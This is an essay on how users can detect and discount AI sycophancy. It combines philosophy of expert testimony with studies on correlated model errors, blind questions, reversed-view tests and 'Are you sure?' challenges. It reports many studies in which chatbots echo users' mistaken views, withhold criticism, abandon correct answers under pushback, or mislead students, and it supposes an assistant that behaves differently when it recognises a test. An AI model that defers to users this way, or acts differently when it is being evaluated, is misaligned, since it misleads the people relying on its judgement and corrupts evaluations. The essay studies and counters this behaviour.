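AI makers lose customers over deference mainly when users later find out that they were wrong, so competition does least to limit deference on questions whose answers users never get to check. A programmer whose assistant approves a faulty design will discover the fault when the software fails, and may switch to another product. Someone whose assistant wrongly agrees with her about her sinuses may recover anyway and stay a satisfied customer.

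The woman can use the maker's interest in approval to decide which answers to discount, though not to work out how often the assistant defers. That interest gives her little reason to doubt a reply when she has shown no opinion on the question, and more reason when the assistant agrees with her. If anything, it makes disagreement more credible.

### Does judging an expert take expertise?

Levy thinks none of Goldman's criteria can do what Goldman wanted, because in the disputes where novices most need help, applying the criteria well takes expertise that novices lack. He accepts that people use the criteria and that they often give the right answer.

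Novices can't use credentials to decide which experts to trust when both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaigns of doubt that Levy discusses. Looking at interests doesn't settle the question either, because each side accuses the other. Industry pays some critics of climate science, and those critics reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Levy doesn't regard the two accusations as equally good, but he argues that seeing why requires knowing how the science works. He compares a novice who tries to settle such matters to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in a field outside their own.

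Levy argues that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a university will trust the people it gives degrees to. If that first trust is misplaced, careful checking will only spread the mistake. Critics took this to mean that novices cannot gain knowledge from experts at all. In *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), Levy replies that he doubts only that Goldman's criteria are the foundation of this knowledge, not that novices can have it or that it is rationally justified.

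*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise a witness who is speaking outside their field by examining the witness's credentials and track record. Levy could reply that a juror who does so is relying on whoever issued the credentials. Similarly, a user who consults a benchmark has to trust the researchers' choice of questions and their AI judges, and she can do little to verify either.

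This difficulty does not apply to planted errors. A piano teacher who tells the assistant that G major has one flat already knows that this is wrong, so she can see whether it corrects her without judging a medical dispute or relying on anyone's certificate. Levy allows that novices can check some records in this way, but expects the disputes those records could settle to have ended long ago, because people would already have used them. That may be true of public controversies such as climate change, but whether a particular assistant gives way to a particular user is a new question each time. Her test is also private, so a developer cannot prepare a model for it as it could for a published benchmark.

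Levy's objection applies again when she moves from the piano to her headache. She must assume that an assistant that corrects her about key signatures would also correct her about sinuses, and she has no medical knowledge to check this. Planted errors also can't reveal a mistake that she and the assistant share. If it corrected 20 errors out of 20, that would be good evidence that it is willing to contradict her, but she would still have to rely on other people to judge whether it knows enough about headaches to do so when it should.

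## Second opinions from other chatbots and from people

The woman with the headache can't use planted errors to find a mistake she shares with her assistant, so she might look for another opinion. Suppose she pastes her first message, including her guess about her sinuses, into two more chatbots, and both agree with her. Three chatbots now agree with her, but how much that supports her guess depends on why they agree.

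### Why numbers alone don't count

As Goldman's guru and rumour examples showed, a crowd can agree without adding any evidence. A small circle of opinion-makers can have the same effect as a single guru.

Each further opinion counts as a full piece of extra evidence only if it is conditionally independent of the others. This means that a second chatbot must be equally likely to catch a user's mistake whether or not the first caught it, and, when the user is right, equally likely to disagree wrongly whether or not the first did. Most real cases fall between full independence and pure copying.

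Goldman concludes that a novice shouldn't side with a group just because it is larger. A few reliable experts who reached their views separately can outweigh many who follow one another. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not expect a novice to trust the creationists more, because he assumes that they depend more on their opinion leaders.

Chatbots that agree may not have reached their answers independently. If the user told them all her view, they may all be deferring to her. Their developers may have trained them on much the same text, or trained one model on another's answers and so passed on its mistakes. Chatbots that search the web may have read the same page. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how agents that read the same feed can reach an apparent consensus that hides gaps in the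 evidence.

Repeated answers from one chatbot are even less independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered each hard science question 50 times. On 77% of the questions, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

### Three assistants that know the user's view

In the simple model of deference, an assistant that echoes its user half the time, and is otherwise right 90% of the time, agrees with 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.73. If three such assistants defer independently, as though each tossed its own coin, and their own errors are also independent, the ratios multiply:

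(0.95 / 0.55)³ ≈ 5.2

Unanimous agreement would then raise the woman's confidence from 50% to 84%. But she sent all three the same message. Suppose its wording makes either all of them defer or none of them:

P(all agree | claim true) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.8645

P(all agree | claim false) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.5005

The ratio is 1.73 again, so the two extra chatbots added nothing. The exact match is specific to these numbers, as the table shows. But when either all the chatbots defer or none do, the ratio cannot exceed 1/d, which is 2 here, no matter how many she asks.

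| Deference rate d | One assistant agrees | Three agree, each deferring independently | Three agree, deferring all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 729 | 729 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 110 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 5.2 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.7 | 1.18 |

The top row also describes assistants that don't know the woman's view. Its ratio of 729 is correct only if their errors are independent. If they always make the same mistakes, three assistants provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is 9. That is still higher than the ratio for three assistants that know her view and echo it half the time.

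Shared deference also changes what a split verdict means. Suppose two chatbots agree with her and one disagrees. If each defers independently, the split counts 3 to 1 against her, because the disagreement is strong evidence and the agreements are weak. If her wording makes either all of them defer or none, the disagreement shows that none did. The two agreements were therefore independent judgments, and the split counts 9 to 1 in her favour. That gives her more reason for confidence than if all three had agreed. Unless she knows which case applies, she can't tell whether a two-to-one vote in her favour is evidence for or against her view.

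Different models respond to the same cues. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the models. The effect of ending the question with "right?" varied between models, and many newer ones agreed less.

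The pattern extends to factual questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 of them, and every model was less accurate when the user stated a wrong opinion. Accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, when the wording presented the opinion as shared between user and model ("We think the answer is X").

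A wording that makes every model more deferential doesn't necessarily make them defer on the same questions. But Seo and colleagues found that opinions had more influence on topics such as biographies and sports, so the models probably defer on some of the same questions. The true ratio for three assistants like those in the example is probably between 1.73 and 5.2.

### How often models make the same mistake

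If the woman concealed her view, the chatbots could no longer echo it, but they might still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

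Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A user who consulted both could mistake their shared errors for agreement between two independent sources.

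These figures show how often two wrong models give the same wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers are always the same, it matters more how often models go wrong on the same question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the nine were worth:

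effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With a correlation of 0.39, nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

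In the same study, groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison favors people, because the study would have counted a mistake that most of them made as the right answer.

Later studies also found that models share errors, to different degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged other models' answers were worth 3.5 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Those three models together are worth about 1.2 independent votes by Kohli's formula.

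A whole group of models can still fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from those correlations.

A majority vote can also do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a novice would not have known which model to believe.

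Choosing chatbots from different companies may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models from a set of 15 open-weight models, reading their verdicts from internal activity as well as from written answers. With one method of reading internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9% of false claims) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

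The reason is that joint mistakes depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two assistants each err with probability p, they both err with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two assistants each have an error rate (p) of 0.1 and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, both accept a false claim 4.6% of the time and a true one 84.6% of the time. They are therefore about 18 times as likely to both accept a true claim as a false one, compared with 81 times if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 raises this ratio to about 23, while halving the error rate instead raises it to about 43. A user who has to choose is therefore usually better off with accurate assistants than with ones that are merely different from each other.

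A user who doesn't know the answer can still catch some mistakes that two chatbots share by asking both about a claim and its exact opposite in separate conversations. If both chatbots accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both are wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer to someone who doesn't know which claim is true.

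### A doctor, a document or a critic

A doctor can gather evidence the woman didn't select, which no chatbot working from her message can do. The doctor can examine her and ask about symptoms she left out, such as whether light makes the pain worse. This is one of Goldman's routes to independence, since the doctor's judgement needn't depend on hers. That judgement becomes less independent if she opens with "three chatbots say it's my sinuses", or if the doctor types her summary into a chatbot and reads out the reply. A second doctor may add less than the first, since their training may have influenced them in similar ways.

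A primary document, such as a clinical guideline or the study that an assistant cites, was written before a user asked her question, so her view could not have influenced its contents. Her view can still affect which document she reads, whether she finds it herself or an assistant that knows her view picks it. If she searches for "sinus headache symptoms", she will mostly find pages about sinus headaches, so she should search for the symptoms themselves. Several health pages copied from one another are not independent evidence. She is better off finding the guideline or study they rely on, though she may need help to understand it.

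She could also give a second assistant her symptoms and the first one's answer, and ask what is wrong with the answer. This is Goldman's other route to independence, and it works only if the critic would have caught a mistake. It's better if she doesn't say whose answer it is, because Seo and colleagues found that opinions credited to another AI had some effect on models, though less than those credited to other outside sources. Even without a name, the answer can still carry her influence. If the first assistant took "sinuses" from her, the critic receives her own guess along with an argument for it.

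AI reviewers miss many errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12.1% of the errors in scientific manuscripts when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when asked to verify the content. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in Korean code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. The comparison is also tentative because Song could not check the first model's review records against its raw output.

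Critics also object to correct work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real papers without planted errors. For most systems, a panel of adjudicators judged fewer than 10% of the objections clearly false. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, the panel judged 30% of these objections false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers.

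*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer that confidently rejected a correct answer of 17, and the model under review then changed it to 7. The weakest reviewer often restated the reasoning in polished language and declared it correct instead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic objects to half of all wrong answers and a tenth of right ones. An objection is then 5 to 1 evidence against the answer, while no objection is only 1.8 to 1 evidence for it, about as much as agreement from an assistant that echoes its user half the time. The woman learns more from a specific objection than from no objection, especially if she can check it herself. If the critic points out that the first answer never asked about sensitivity to light, she can turn on a lamp and see whether the light bothers her.

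## Hiding or reversing your own view

An assistant can defer only to a view it can detect. The woman with the headache controls much of what it reads, so she can leave out her guess, or claim the opposite, and see whether the answer changes. This takes no medical knowledge. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found Reddit users who already do something similar by testing chatbots for consistency.

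### The blind question

A question is blind if the assistant cannot tell from it which answer the user favours. Suppose a user writes: "I've had awful sinus pressure for a week. It's a sinus infection, right?" A blind version would be: "For a week I've had a blocked nose and a dull pain behind my eyes. What are the most likely causes, and which symptoms would tell them apart?" This leaves out the user's guess and request for confirmation, and replaces "sinus pressure", which assumes a cause, with what the user feels.

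In the simple model of deference, an assistant asked a blind question has no guess to echo, so it gives its own judgement. If that judgement is right 90% of the time and the assistant names her sinuses, the likelihood ratio is 9, however often it would have deferred. If she had stated her guess and the assistant echoed her half the time, its agreement would have a ratio of only 1.73. But a blind answer doesn't show whether the assistant tends to defer, and it can still contain a mistake that she and the assistant share.

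*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how the form of a message affects an AI's reply. The researchers began with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question in ten other ways. Two were plain statements, one affirming the claim and one denying it. The other eight presented the claim or its denial as a belief or a conviction, either in the first person or attributed to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

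Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to the other forms scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy also rose with how certain the user claimed to be. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the estimates were −2.93 for questions, −0.14 for plain statements, 0.72 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions. Most of the increase came from stating the claim instead of asking about it, and very little came from being "convinced" instead of believing. First-person wording scored 0.88, and "the user believes" or "the user is convinced" scored 0.66.

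The gap between questions and statements may exaggerate the benefit of asking, because a question contains no opinion for the reply to agree with, so a judge has less to mark down. The topics had no correct answers, so the study doesn't show that questions produce more accurate replies. It still suggests an easy change of habit. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, recommends asking "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true".

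Even "Is X true?" mentions only one answer. Parikh's study of personal decisions, which covered 45 models in July 2026 and 106 by October, shows why this matters. It used 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as calling a cat Luna or Willow. Each model had to answer yes or no about both options, in separate conversations, so a model that consistently preferred one name would say yes half the time. When asked "Is Luna the better choice?", the models said yes 48% of the time on average, or 31% when the message also listed Willow. When asked "Should I go with Luna?", they said yes 71% of the time, so they must often have approved both names. Approving both is consistent, because either name might be good enough, but a user who asked only about Luna could mistake the approval for a preference. Users can avoid this by asking an open question, or by listing the alternatives and asking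 for a choice.

Parikh focused on tag questions, which end a statement with a request for confirmation. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got 27 percentage points more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?", and the difference was in the same direction in 103 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral question, "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average, with significant decreases in 35 models and significant increases in 8. In five of six model families, the oldest releases agreed as much or more after "right?", and the newest agreed less. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less after "right?" but 14 points more after "maybe?".

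Newer models resist some attempts to fish for agreement, depending on the wording. A user who announced "I've settled on Luna" got more agreement from nearly every model, including those that most resisted "right?". Parikh concludes that the models respond to how the request is constructed. The study required one-word answers, and its results can't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose.

Sounding unsure isn't reliable protection either. When Seo and colleagues tested factual questions, models were swayed least by opinions the user was "not very sure" about, which fits the results of Dubois's team but not Parikh's. Part of the explanation may be that "maybe?" weakens the claim to saying that Luna might be better. Parikh tried to limit this reading by comparing "I should go with Luna, maybe?" with "I should go with Luna, right?", and the gap was still 21 points. Since the effect of hesitation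 seems to depend on the type of question and the grammar, a user is safer leaving out her view than softening it.

Telling the assistant to disregard the user's view is also no substitute for hiding it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes disputes in which the user was one of the parties. Instructions to ignore this, or to answer as if the model didn't know it, had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B and only slightly reduced GPT-4.1's bias towards the user. The instruction "Don't be sycophantic" made GPT-4.1 biased against the user. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy made a Llama model agree more and two Claude models disagree more.

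### The third-person version

Sometimes a user's question gives away which answer she would prefer. If she asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's birthday dinner, the assistant can guess that she hopes to hear no. She can instead describe an episode between two sisters, without saying she is one of them.

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Each model first commented on the actions of a "narrator", and then received the same text as a message from the user. Of the cases where it had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7% and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.3%, with the other models in between. Changes in the opposite direction were much rarer, and Claude made none. The prompts may account for part of the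 difference between the two conditions, because the researchers asked for an evaluation of the narrator but sent the user's message without asking for one.

If the third-person verdict is harsher, the woman has learned that the assistant was treating her differently, but not that the harsher verdict is correct. The harsher reply may only be less tactful, so she should compare who the assistant says was at fault in each reply, not the tone.

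For factual questions, attributing your guess to someone else, as in "my friend thinks it's my sinuses", hides whose opinion it is but still gives the assistant an answer to follow. In the study by Dubois's team, the wording "the user believes" barely helped. Shapira and colleagues found that models also followed false claims from neutral third parties, and in Seo's experiment, attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 16 percentage points. The third-person version works best when it presents the problem as someone else's and leaves out everyone's diagnosis.

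### The reversed-view test

The woman can measure deference directly by claiming conflicting views. She pastes the same description of her symptoms into two new conversations, with memory switched off. In one she adds "I think it's my sinuses", and in the other "I think it's migraine". Everything else should stay the same, including how confident she sounds.

Suppose the assistant's own judgement is the same in both conversations, and sinuses and migraine are the only possible causes. The assistant will agree with whichever of her two claims matches that judgement, whether or not it is deferring. It will agree with the other only if it defers, which has probability d. The share of questions on which it agrees with both sides therefore estimates d. This share doesn't depend on which answer is true, so agreement with both sides has a likelihood ratio of 1.

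If the assistant gives the same verdict both times, it must have contradicted her once. A contradiction keeps its full ratio of 9 in this model, so the repeated verdict does too. The table shows the possible results for an assistant that defers half the time and otherwise judges with 90% accuracy.

| Answer when she suggests sinuses | Answer when she suggests migraine | Probability if the cause is her sinuses | Probability if the cause is migraine | Confidence in sinuses, starting at 50% |
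|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinuses | Migraine | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sinuses | Sinuses | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| Migraine | Migraine | 5% | 45% | 10% |
| Migraine | Sinuses | 0% | 0% | Cannot happen |

If she had asked only once and stated her real view, the assistant's agreement would have raised her confidence to 63%. The reversed-view test replaces that weak evidence with either strong evidence or none. If d were 0.8, she would learn nothing about her headache from four tests in five, though she would learn a good deal about the assistant.

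If she has time for only one of the two conversations, she should argue for the answer she doubts. If the assistant says "sinuses" after she suggests migraine, it is disagreeing with her, and its answer has a ratio of 9 in favour of her real guess. A blind question would give her that ratio every time, so it is better for finding out about her headache, but she would learn more about the assistant from the reversed-view test.

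*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) applied the test to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, using 25 pairs of opposing claims with 20 trials per claim. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite claim about as often, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books, although the first result alone looks like deference. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. It agreed with plainly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, in fewer than 6% of trials. A user who estimated d from questions like the shape of the Earth would therefore badly underestimate it for matters of taste, and possibly for uncertain diagnoses.

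A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of d. If an assistant agrees with both sides on three of ten questions, the best estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

### When the reversed-view test misleads

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose an assistant defers 20% of the time and otherwise has no firm view, so it picks sinuses or migraine at random in each conversation. It will agree with any claim 60% of the time, and with both of two opposite claims 36% of the time, nearly double its real deference rate. But it will also disagree with both claims 16% of the time, which a stable assistant never does. Subtracting 16% from 36% gives 20%, the correct value of d.

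This subtraction works however unstable the assistant's own judgement is. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that it agrees with each of the two opposite claims, then

P(agrees with both) − P(disagrees with both) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

and in the simple model the right-hand side always equals d. Parikh's figures allow the same calculation. After "I've settled on Luna", the models agreed about 72% of the time, averaged over both options, so agreement with both was about 44 percentage points more common than disagreement with both. With the neutral question, the difference was about −4 points.

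If an assistant also contradicts users by reflex at a rate r, the subtraction gives d − r. An assistant that deferred and contradicted equally often would score zero, the same as one that did neither. The woman could still notice the problem, because the assistant would often disagree with both of her claims. For a single question that matters to her, she can run each version two or three times. If the assistant gives different verdicts on identical prompts, it has no settled judgement on the question.

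The assistant might also recognise the test. If memory is on, the second conversation may include a record of the first. Even without memory, a blunt pair of claims can look like a test. Suppose an assistant normally defers half the time, but recognises half of all tests and never defers when it recognises one. It will agree with both sides only 25% of the time, and the woman will think it more independent than it is. Its answer about her headache would be no worse, because an assistant that stops deferring during the test is giving her the judgement she wanted. Parikh raises a related concern that developers may have trained models on requests similar to those in published tests. A test with fixed wording would then show no problem, even though the models still deferred to users who phrased things differently.

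How a user words the pretended views can also affect the result. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) used a graded form of the reversed-view test and had two AI models write the users' messages. In conversation, every model they tested had a Pander Score 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's messages than on the other's, although the rankings hardly changed. A graded comparison also detects deference that changes only how confident the answer sounds, which the table above would miss.

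Nor can the test reveal a mistake that the woman and the assistant share, since that would produce the same verdict in both conversations.

### "Are you sure?"

In a challenge test, the user expresses doubt about the assistant's answer, without giving a new fact or argument, and sees whether the answer changes. According to Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, earlier studies found that models often dropped correct answers when asked "Are you sure?". *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) extended the test over several rounds and recorded after each one whether the answer had changed and whether it was right.

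Studies disagree about whether models defer more to an opinion stated at the start or to a later challenge. Jain's team cite a study in which models agreed more often when the user gave a view in the first message, but Ping's team found more deference when a false claim came as a challenge to an earlier answer. A model may therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other.

If an assistant keeps its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", that is good evidence that it doesn't defer to doubt alone, but it might also keep its answer when given a good reason to change it. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the question can also prompt the assistant to look again and find a real mistake.

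Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time when it hasn't seen the user's view. When challenged, it abandons 30% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If it keeps its first answer, that answer has about a 95% chance of being right. If it changes its answer, the first one still has about a 79% chance of being right, because the assistant started with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. A user who always accepted the changed answer would therefore be wrong about four times in five.

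A revised answer deserves more weight if it comes with a reason the user can check, such as a symptom the assistant had overlooked. If the assistant only apologises and adopts the other answer, the user has no reason to prefer it to the first.

### What gives the user away

A neutral question doesn't hide the user's view if the assistant already has a record of it. Many assistants store a profile of the user or can search earlier conversations. If the woman complained about her sinuses last week, the assistant may receive that complaint along with today's question.

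Jain and colleagues studied how such background affects advice. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, based on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

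Without any background, the models failed this way in 30% to 73% of replies. A profile distilled from the student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 25 points.

Knowledge of the user's opinions can't explain all of this. Conversations that contained nothing about the student raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. Jain suggests in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have had more influence than the facts they contained.

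In a second experiment, two of the models explained political topics, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model could infer those views accurately from earlier conversations. This is closer to the woman's problem, because the models adapted to opinions that the students hadn't stated in their questions.

A user's feelings can affect a model's answer even when they reveal no opinion. Li and colleagues told models that the user had recently been lonely, distressed, happy or in some other mood, then repeated their comparison. The share of critical judgements that models withheld rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points for lonely users, 10.3 for distressed users and 7.8 for happy ones. When the posts expressed opinions instead of describing conduct, models told of a negative mood more often avoided taking any position.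 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more affected when users described their distress in the conversation than when a background profile mentioned it. A user who wants a frank judgement could therefore ask for it in a new conversation, before describing how upset she is.

Word choice can also reveal a view. *SWAYed by False Premises* tested six models with wording that took a position for granted without adding any argument or fact, and found that this wording made their answers more sycophantic. For example, "Which decongestant will clear this headache fastest?" assumes that congestion is the cause. To find such assumptions, the user can ask herself whether someone who believed the opposite could have sent the same message.

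### What hiding a view costs

The reversed-view test takes at least two conversations, and more if the user repeats each version. That is too much trouble for most questions, unless software does it for her. A blind question takes almost no extra effort, so it makes sense to start with one and save the reversed-view test for decisions with serious consequences.

She may also remove information that the assistant needs. Switching off memory hides her old remarks about sinuses, but it may also hide her age, her allergies and the medicines she takes. Presenting herself as "a friend" could make the assistant less likely to ask about them. She should copy the relevant facts into the new question, whichever answer they favour, and leave out only her conclusion. In the reversed-view test, she should change only the view she claims to hold and never invent a symptom. If she invented one, a different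 answer would be a proper response to different evidence.

A user's opinion can also improve the answer. In Seo's experiment, models corrected an average of 53% of the answers they had got wrong on their own when the user gave a correct opinion, and abandoned about 20% of the answers they had got right when the user gave an incorrect one. An assistant that knows what a well-informed user thinks may therefore be right more often than one that doesn't. But its answer then partly reflects her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice if she treats the answer as independent evidence.

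She can keep much of this benefit by first asking without mentioning her guess and noting the answer, which her guess can't have influenced. She can then say that she suspected her sinuses, and why. If the assistant changes its answer and points to a fact she has just supplied, it may have corrected a real mistake. If it changes its answer when she has added only her suspicion, she should rely on the first answer.

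## Whether users notice deference

Testing for deference by planting errors or reversing one's stated view takes effort, and users have little reason to try unless they already suspect deference. Most people just read the reply, and in experiments, most people who do this miss deference unless it is excessive.

### Novices whose chatbot backs their mistakes

For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one kind as the other. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes.

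Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions inferred each student's misconceptions and passed them to whichever chatbot the student was using. Only the high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic. Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed.

The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0% is the faulty program's performance and 100% is that of a fully repaired one. Students averaged 49.3% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 4.8% with the other. Scores varied widely, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003). Students put mistaken ideas to both chatbots, and relied on both, about equally often. But over-reliance, which here means acting on a chatbot's endorsement of a mistaken idea, made up 47.4% of interactions with the high-sycophancy chatbot and 3% with the other. The low-sycophancy chatbot also weakened students'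 wrong beliefs, while the high-sycophancy one had no significant effect on them.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Twelve had noticed none. Five had noticed something but attributed it to the depth of the explanations, the formatting or the tone. Seven described something like sycophancy, such as one chatbot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives.

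The paper reports these answers inconsistently. In its opening figure, it correctly reports that 71% of the students (17 of 24) did not notice sycophancy. In its summary of findings, it reports that 71% detected no difference at all, but only 50% said that. Even the correct percentage is a rough estimate because the sample is so small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 87%.

The students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, but they gave the low-sycophancy chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternatives and felt that their program had improved more with it. So they sensed part of the effect, but some blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open questions. A third student rejected a correct warning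 from the low-sycophancy chatbot, then rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

The gap in performance probably overstates what a user would gain by switching between ordinary assistants, because the low-sycophancy chatbot effectively had a list of the student's mistakes, which no ordinary assistant has. The students' failure to notice the difference is harder to dismiss, because the contrast was extreme and they used both chatbots within 90 minutes, whereas most users have only one assistant. However, each student used the chatbots on different programs, so nobody saw both answer the same question. Students might also have noticed more deference if they had been told to look for it.

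### Praise can give a shifting opinion away

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars for about six minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot always began with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. For half the participants, it then argued only for their side, while for the others it kept presenting both sides. Within each half, its tone was complimentary for some participants and neutral for the rest.

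Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed by saying how much they agreed with statements such as that it was pretending in order to please its users. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more authentic.

| Tone | Chatbot adopts the user's side | Chatbot keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

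When chatbots gave compliments, one that changed its position seemed less authentic than one that didn't, but when they used a neutral tone, it seemed more authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but become suspicious of several together. The overall pattern is small but statistically significant (p = .033). Judging by the paper's standard errors, neither difference is convincing on its own, so it is safer to conclude that praise changes how people see a shifting opinion than that a neutral tone makes the shift attractive.

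As a more direct measure of noticing, participants in the experiment also rated how far they agreed that the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs. The average was 4.58 out of 7 when it had done so and 4.01 when it had presented both sides throughout. Participants therefore noticed some difference, but they rated a chatbot that never took their side nearly as high as one that always did.

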